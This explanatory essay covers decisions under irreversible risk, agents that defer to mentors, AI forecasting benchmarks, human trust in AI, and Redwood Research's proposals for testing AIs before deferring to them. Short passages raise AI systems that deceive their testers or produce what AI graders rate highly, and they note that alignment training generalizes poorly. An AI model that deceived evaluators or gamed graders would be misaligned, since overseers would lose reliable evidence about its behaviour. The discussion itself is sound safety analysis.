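So far, the most the government could lose by doing nothing was a possible gain of 10. Now suppose that, whichever ecologist is right, the pest will destroy more crops unless the government releases the beetles. Releasing them still leads to either a gain of 10 or a loss of 100.

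| Cost of doing nothing | Credence in A needed for release | Expected value at even credence | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 30 | 64% | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 60 | 36% | Release | Release | Do nothing |

Expected value at even credence and minimax regret both favor a release when the loss from doing nothing exceeds 45. Maximin favors a release only when that loss exceeds 100, because it uses only the worst outcome of each action and not the probability that A is right.

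A pilot can be more valuable when delay is harmful. If doing nothing has a value of −60, the 90% reliable test becomes worth running, because a result in B's favor would stop a release the government would otherwise make. Releasing the beetles at once has an expected value of −45, compared with −31.5 for testing first and following the result. Testing would still be better if the months it took added another 10 in crop damage.

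A decision-maker who says "when in doubt, don't" is therefore assuming that doing nothing will cause little harm or that someone can still act later. That may be true of the beetles if the pest spreads slowly, but it is not true of a hospital that will run out of beds in two weeks.

### A pessimistic agent

Researchers have also studied systems that face many decisions, any of which could be irreversible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. In one world, an agent earns a reward of 1 in every round as long as it chooses action *a*, but if it ever chooses *b*, it earns nothing from then on. In another world, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out by experiment without risking the loss of all future rewards, so it needs prior knowledge or someone to ask.

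Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that can hand any decision to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a program already known to be safe. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities of many *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive.
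2. It keeps the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%.
3. It finds the worst expected reward that these models predict for each possible plan, and picks the plan whose worst case is best.
4. It picks one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst case by a random margin, or if the worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

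Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened. For any event that a computer could detect within set limits on time and memory, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w

Here w is the starting probability of a pessimistic model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, any observation that counts against this model counts equally against the true one. While the agent still considers the pessimistic model, every plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it in advance.

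The result assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the caution it requires can be extreme. If w is one in a million, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. The agent must then take seriously almost every disaster it can imagine. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Michael Cohen (2020) says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes in a comment on the post that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. There is also no practical way to run the agent with anything but very simple sets of models, because the calculations are far too large.

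A lower β causes the opposite problem. With β at 95% and a credence of 96% in ecologist A, the agent would consider only A's model and ignore B's warning, however large a loss B predicted. An expected-value calculation would give a larger loss more weight.

### How often an agent has to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) estimate how much help an agent needs. They score each round by the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the scores. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all. The total risk therefore has to shrink as the number of rounds grows, which a low average error rate does not guarantee.

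They first prove that this is impossible in general. If an agent asks for help in an ever smaller share of rounds, there are worlds in which it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though its mentor never would. To get a positive result, they make three main assumptions:

1. An action that the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation. The difference in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the situations.
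2. The agent can tell how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.
3. The mentor follows a fixed policy from a family that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. For some families, the situations must also be partly random.

Their agent uses a version of the Hedge algorithm to choose among the mentor's possible policies. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation, and asks for help if not. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

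Suppose n numbers describe each situation and the agent acts for T rounds. Leaving aside constants, the agent's chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T, which shrinks toward zero as T grows. The number of times the agent asks for help grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · log T, so the share of rounds in which it asks also shrinks toward zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds where each action affects what happens next. It also reduces the number of requests to the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The next table illustrates that rate with every constant set to 1.

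| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million rounds with a request | Rounds before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

Real situations usually take far more than ten numbers to describe, so the guarantee allows the agent to keep asking almost all the time. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that giving the agent data beforehand could greatly reduce its requests. They also point out that the method needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. A detector that missed the camel in the meadow would let the agent act without asking.

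### A mentor without a record

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent is almost as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may too. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only actions the agent chooses itself, so the mentor can still cause an unprecedented disaster. They acknowledge that their safety argument relies on trusting the mentor not to.

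The agent asks for help mainly in unfamiliar situations, where the mentor may have no record either. Suppose 1% of situations are unfamiliar, and the mentor chooses safely in 99.9% of familiar situations and 80% of unfamiliar ones. The mentor's overall record is then 99.7%. But it earned that record almost entirely in familiar situations, which the agent learns to handle itself. The mentor is then asked only about unfamiliar ones, where it is wrong a fifth of the time, and its chance of giving ten safe answers in a row is 11%.

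Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. That is reasonable advice for a surgical robot, which a hospital can decide not to buy, but it doesn't help when the unfamiliar situation arises anyway, as with a new disease.

An advisor can be useful without knowing the best action. Kosoy's theorem requires only that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent can then learn to do much better than the advisor. Where stopping is safe, the advisor may not need to know much about the new situation to avoid traps. Suppose a self-driving car can't identify an object in the road and a driver takes over. The driver may not recognize the object either, but on an empty street, braking is usually enough.

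Suppose the government deciding on the beetle consults such a mentor, a retired biologist who has never seen a similar release. If she says "wait", the government loses little by listening, because waiting was already the better choice. If she says "release", her advice must meet the same standard as the greenhouse test, so a government that began at 50% would need to think her more than 91% reliable on this question. Her past successes elsewhere can't establish that, though an argument about what the beetle can eat might.

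When doing nothing is as harmful as a wrong release, waiting is no longer safe. The mentor then has to know something about the new situation, and the government can't use a guarantee that assumes she has this knowledge to determine whether she does.

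## Deferring to AI on questions where it has no record

An AI system could take the retired biologist's place. Several now forecast about as well as the best humans, answer within minutes and give detailed reasons. But their track records come from particular kinds of question, which don't include the effects of releasing a foreign beetle on an island.

### What the forecasting scores cover

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Software generates the test's *dataset questions* from public data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. The *market questions* come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and are mostly about single events.

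In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

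Parity here means the test could not detect a difference. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions, so the Institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on those. It warns that this estimate grows less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new forecasts from them in autumn 2026.

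Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial reason to object, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. The questions also weren't the kind that decision-makers find hard. The market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data.

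The Institute says market questions often require judgment about novel events, but the two organizations seem to mean different things by "novel". A World Cup is a new event of a familiar kind, and forecasters have decades of goal counts to work from.

Good Judgment also asks where the accuracy comes from. In earlier research by the Institute, forecasts by the language model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. The *Financial Times* later tested an AI forecaster on US interest-rate decisions. It did about as well as the market, and its explanations cited trackers of market prices. If the best AI systems owe much of their accuracy to other people's forecasts, they would lose that accuracy on a question with no market, such as the one about the beetle.

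Nobody has shown that the best systems depend on markets this much. GPT-4.5 is an old model, and in the Institute's preliminary rankings, 17 AI entries outranked the superforecasters on dataset questions, which have no prediction-market price to copy. Good Judgment's evidence that its forecasters do better is also weak. Before the Federal Reserve's decision in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only 0.006, and one decision isn't enough to distinguish good judgment from overconfidence. The company also cites professional forecasters' large lead over AI in Metaculus's competitions, but in the summer 2026 season a team of the ten best bots matched them.

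### From "will it happen?" to "what would happen if?"

The government needs to know what the beetles would do if it released them, which is a conditional question. In November 2026, Alexander reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

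Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who uses it to make a choice. Suppose a country's economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time when the economy is weak and 40% of the time when it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has an 80% chance of still being weak the next year, and a strong one has a 20% chance of becoming weak. A perfect forecaster would then give a 60% chance of a weak economy next year if the opposition wins, and 35% if it loses. The election has no effect on the economy, and the forecasts differ only because the opposition wins more often when the economy is already weak.

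To answer the causal question, the forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in who wins. Whoever wins, the chance is 80% after a weak economy and 20% after a strong one. Real elections involve many such factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a human about, though an AI system could forecast all of them fairly easily. But only one of the combinations will occur, so we can check only a tiny share of the forecasts against what happens. Leaving out an important factor would also bias the answer, and the bias would not show up in any score.

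The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can replay the game from the same position many times and record how often each outcome occurs. They can also return to a saved game, change one decision and measure its effect. This lets them score ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts on the same games, and measure how much an AI system's accuracy drops from one type to the next.

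Alexander thinks the loss might be similar in the real world, even though real events are harder to predict. That is plausible but untested, so the games are a kind of seed question. Freeciv's rules also stay the same during a game, so unless the researchers change them partway through, the experiments can't show how well an AI copes when causes stop having their usual effects.

Forecasts of distant events can't be checked for years. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The first gave 7%, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. The second gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The three forecasters agree, but they may well have relied on the same evidence, and nobody can score them until 2040.

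Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. The systems put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that is working for such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at, which he admits is "a bad look". He may be right, since superforecasters had underestimated AI progress for years, but anyone who dislikes a forecast could give the same reason. A listener can guard against this by deciding whether the systems' track record covers a question before asking it.

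### How people extend trust to new tasks

Many people who rely on AI never look at its test scores. They ask it a few questions and guess from the answers what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make that guess. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

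People usually didn't change their estimate when the two questions were unrelated. A model trained on the judgments predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one. So mistakes appear to affect people's expectations more than successes do.

A model can be at least as good as another on every question and still be worse to rely on. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. After seeing both models work correctly, a user gives the first only arithmetic, which it gets right. The user gives the second all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, and it gets a third of them wrong because it can't do single-variable calculus.

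Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. If a person gives a probability b that the model will be right, the score is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong, where α sets how much a mistake matters. The researchers then rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. Setting α = 1 suits someone who uses the model whenever its chance of being right is at least 50%, and α = 99 suits someone who requires 99%.

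| Model | Required confidence 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (smallest size) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2, smallest version | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, had the best score when mistakes had minor consequences and the worst when they had very serious ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that strong models can give people false confidence.

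In the last column, α = 99 puts nearly all the weight on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. A score of 0.379 means that people gave GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of getting them right, and the figure for Alpaca was only slightly lower. The rescaling also removes most of the credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes. The result therefore shows that people were bad at guessing which questions GPT-4 would get wrong, but not that they would have been safer with Alpaca.

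The models are obsolete now, but people's habits may have changed less. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers fixed its accuracy separately for each task. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required.

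Together, these habits could do harm. Suppose two people move from grammar checking to travel planning, and one of them rated the AI's accuracy 30 points higher on grammar. That person would start out rating it 9 to 12 points higher on travel planning, and would be slow to lower the rating if the AI planned badly. AI systems' scores on many tests rise together, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in expecting rational users to reset their beliefs for each task. But how much of a belief to carry over depends on how closely the two tasks are related, which a user seldom knows when one of them is new.

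### Answers that anyone can check

Trust matters much less when someone can check the answer directly. If an AI names two factors of a 300-digit number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to see whether they are correct. That check would be just as convincing if the AI had never factored a number before or had been wrong a thousand times.

Proof checkers such as Lean do the same for mathematics. The prover writes each step in a formal language, and a small program checks that it follows from the accepted rules. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, though they do have to trust the program, which is the same for every theorem and which many experts have examined. An AI system can therefore settle a kind of problem it has never worked on, and people can rely on the result as soon as the proof passes the check.

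The checker confirms the formal statement, which may not mean what people think it does. For example, no whole number x gives x − y = 0 for every whole number y. But when Lean subtracts one counting number from another, it replaces any negative result with 0. Under that definition, the claim that such an x exists is true, because x = 0 works, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

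Most checks are less strict than Lean's. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the AI is right 60% of the time, more than 99% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right only 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. So a listener who uses an imperfect check still needs to know roughly how often the AI is right, which nobody knows for a new kind of question.

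In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can hand over research tasks with easily measured results even to AI systems they don't trust. But human researchers still have to decide which measurements are worth improving, and some questions are hard to turn into measurements, such as whether a safety method will keep working on more capable models.

An AI's success at checkable problems may reveal little about its judgment on questions where it has no record. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new OpenAI model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Mowshowitz also thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, the wrong answers that get past a weak check won't be a random sample.

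### Judging research without an answer key

There is no quick way to check a judgment about which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident.

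Even experts often disagreed. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Agreement was 68% among confident judgments made after discussion, and an estimated 77% on the final 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

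Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions, with 69% agreement, which implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each proposal answers it. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test on three newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance and the third scored below it. A score below 50% on a test this small may be bad luck, but there was no sign that progress on mathematics had improved this kind of judgment.

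Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so its answer key consists of other researchers' opinions. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. TASTE can show that a model disagrees with experts, but not who is right, which is what a listener most wants to know on an unprecedented question.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six AI models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with papers published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods to human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approach. A field can overlook good ideas, so this difference alone isn't a fault. But experts who reviewed the work without knowing who had written it rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on their chance of success, and the proposals least like any human paper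 did worst.

AI does much better at the parts of research that have clearer standards. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention broader tests in which AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds that of human experts. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with experts on the same ability. An experiment's result can settle whether it was a good choice, but the importance of a research question may be unclear for decades.

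An AI's record can be excellent on one part of a task and very weak on another. A company that asks an AI to plan a research programme would be relying on it for both parts.

### Testing an AI before relying on it

Some safety researchers expect that people will have to defer to AI on such questions anyway, because progress will become too fast for humans to check. In February 2026, Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems that may not be trustworthy, published *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* The post considers how to prepare for an extreme case in which AI systems do nearly all the work of making their successors safe and deciding how to manage the risks. It describes deferring in a hurry as hugely risky and much worse than taking more time, but possibly the best option left if there is no more time.

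The post assumes that the AI isn't deceiving its testers and that nothing else makes its behavior during tests badly misleading. If that assumption is wrong, good results on the following tests would mean little.

**Stand-in domains.** Testers can use a field in which humans already know many of the answers but the AI doesn't. String theory is one example, because physicists have worked on it for decades. Developers would remove that work from the AI's training data, or train the AI only on texts from before a certain date. They would then have the AI work forward from a confused early stage of the subject, and experts could compare its conclusions with what physicists later found.

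Redwood Research thinks stand-in domains would allow the most thorough testing, though they would be laborious to set up. A few stray references in the training data could reveal the answers. As with seed questions, the main limit is that skill at string theory may not carry over to a decision about whether to build a more powerful AI, where the evidence is thinner and people's values matter more.

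Testers could ask the AI questions already addressed in unpublished research, which it couldn't have read, and see whether it reproduces the findings or improves on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organizations that study risks from advanced AI, have such research, and its subjects may be close to those the AI would have to work on. But much of this work is conceptual, with no experiment to confirm it. If the AI reached a different conclusion, the testers would have to judge which was better, as they would on a completely new question.

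Redwood Research also suggests withholding a whole skill from training. Developers could avoid training an AI to make forecasts, then give it large resources, ask for the most accurate forecasts it can produce, and score them against what happens. A good result would show that the AI applies its abilities to a task it was never rewarded for.

The third proposal addresses the gap between tasks people can check and tasks they can't. Testers limit the supervision used in training, for example by checking only short and simple tasks. They then measure the AI's behavior on longer and harder tasks, which they can still check with more effort. Repeating this with different limits shows how quickly behavior gets worse as tasks become longer and harder than those supervised in training.

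Suppose developers supervise two AI systems on one-hour tasks, and each system does acceptable work 95% of the time. The developers then pay experts to check the systems' work on longer tasks.

| Length of task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (supervised in training) | 95% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 93% | 85% |
| 16 hours | 91% | 75% |
| 1,024 hours, if the trend continues | 85% | 45% |

The two systems have the same record on one-hour tasks and differ only on longer ones, so results from the longer tasks are much more useful to someone choosing between them than another thousand one-hour tests would be. The last row, however, is a projection. It assumes that behavior keeps changing at the same rate on tasks nobody can check, but a new kind of mistake might appear only on projects that last for months.

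Redwood Research expects real results to be messier than this, and thinks that checking the work may be a bigger problem than the length of the tasks. If AI systems will work for five months after the handover at 50 times human speed, the developers could first run a one-month trial, which would contain about four years of human work. Experts might then need years to review it, because checking an argument in philosophy or strategy can be as hard as producing one. In some of these fields, more effort doesn't lead to a reliable verdict. Developers who keep adjusting an AI until the reviewers approve may get one that shares the reviewers' mistakes.

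Some actions are also too dangerous to try, such as letting an AI build a more powerful one. Redwood Research therefore expects behavioral tests to help developers make improvements but not to provide high assurance. It thinks the tests would go much better over a few years than in a few rushed months. If the tests leave only one part of the work in doubt, such as strategic decisions, people could keep control of that part and defer to the AI on the rest.

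### How far good behavior carries over

People also infer an advisor's good intentions from past cases. Developers use *alignment training* to make AI systems behave as intended, and they test the result on situations they have thought of. They then have to hope that the systems will behave as intended in other situations.

The evidence on this is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments with older versions of Anthropic's Claude. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Advising someone is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself, so the training improved behavior well beyond the situations it covered. Training on documents explaining how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

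Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful, because it improved the model's score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. Someone who saw only the test score might have preferred this model, even though it had improved only on the kind of case it had practised. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. His *Interpretability team priorities update* is compatible with the May experiments, because some kinds of training generalize much better than others.

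Developers acknowledge similar limits in their own tests. Anthropic used AI agents to find ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in other models, but did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

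If a model doesn't misbehave in any of 300 tests, that is good evidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of situations, but only if those situations come from the same mix as the tests.

### Human advisors lack a record too

A supporter of deferring to AI can reply that human advisors have no record on unprecedented questions either. Redwood Research makes this argument about AI safety, where respected researchers disagree strongly. It names four with very different views and says an AI with judgment as good as any one of theirs would probably be good enough. Human researchers doing the work would disagree too, so the disagreement is no reason to prefer them to AI, though it might still be a reason to think the risk is high whoever does the work.

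The reply is right that a missing record counts equally against the AI and the human expert. But the AI has one advantage, which is that testers can build up evidence about it quickly. They can give the same AI thousands of questions, withhold part of what was known at the time, and see which ways of reasoning would have led to the right answers. They can't retest a human expert on a past epidemic this way, because the expert can't forget how it ended.

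People know much more about how other people behave than about how AI systems do. An employer who has seen someone's work on small projects can often judge how that person will handle a larger one, because people vary in fairly familiar ways. Redwood Research points out that AI systems may vary in ways people haven't seen before, which makes their work on small projects a less informative test.

AI advisors can also share errors more completely than human advisors do. If five human experts each have an independent 20% chance of overlooking a danger, the chance that all five overlook it is about 0.03%. For five copies of an AI that reason in the same way, that chance stays at 20%. Redwood Research therefore suggests using AI systems that reason in different ways.

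An AI that advises the island's government to release the beetles has to meet the same 91% standard as the biologist, and its scores on elections and share prices can't show that it does. The AI might be more useful if the government asked it what would show that ecologist B is wrong. It might propose offering the beetles each of the island's pollinating insects in a sealed room, including the most vulnerable one that earlier tests left out. The ecologists could judge for themselves whether that was a fair test, and then watch what the beetles ate.
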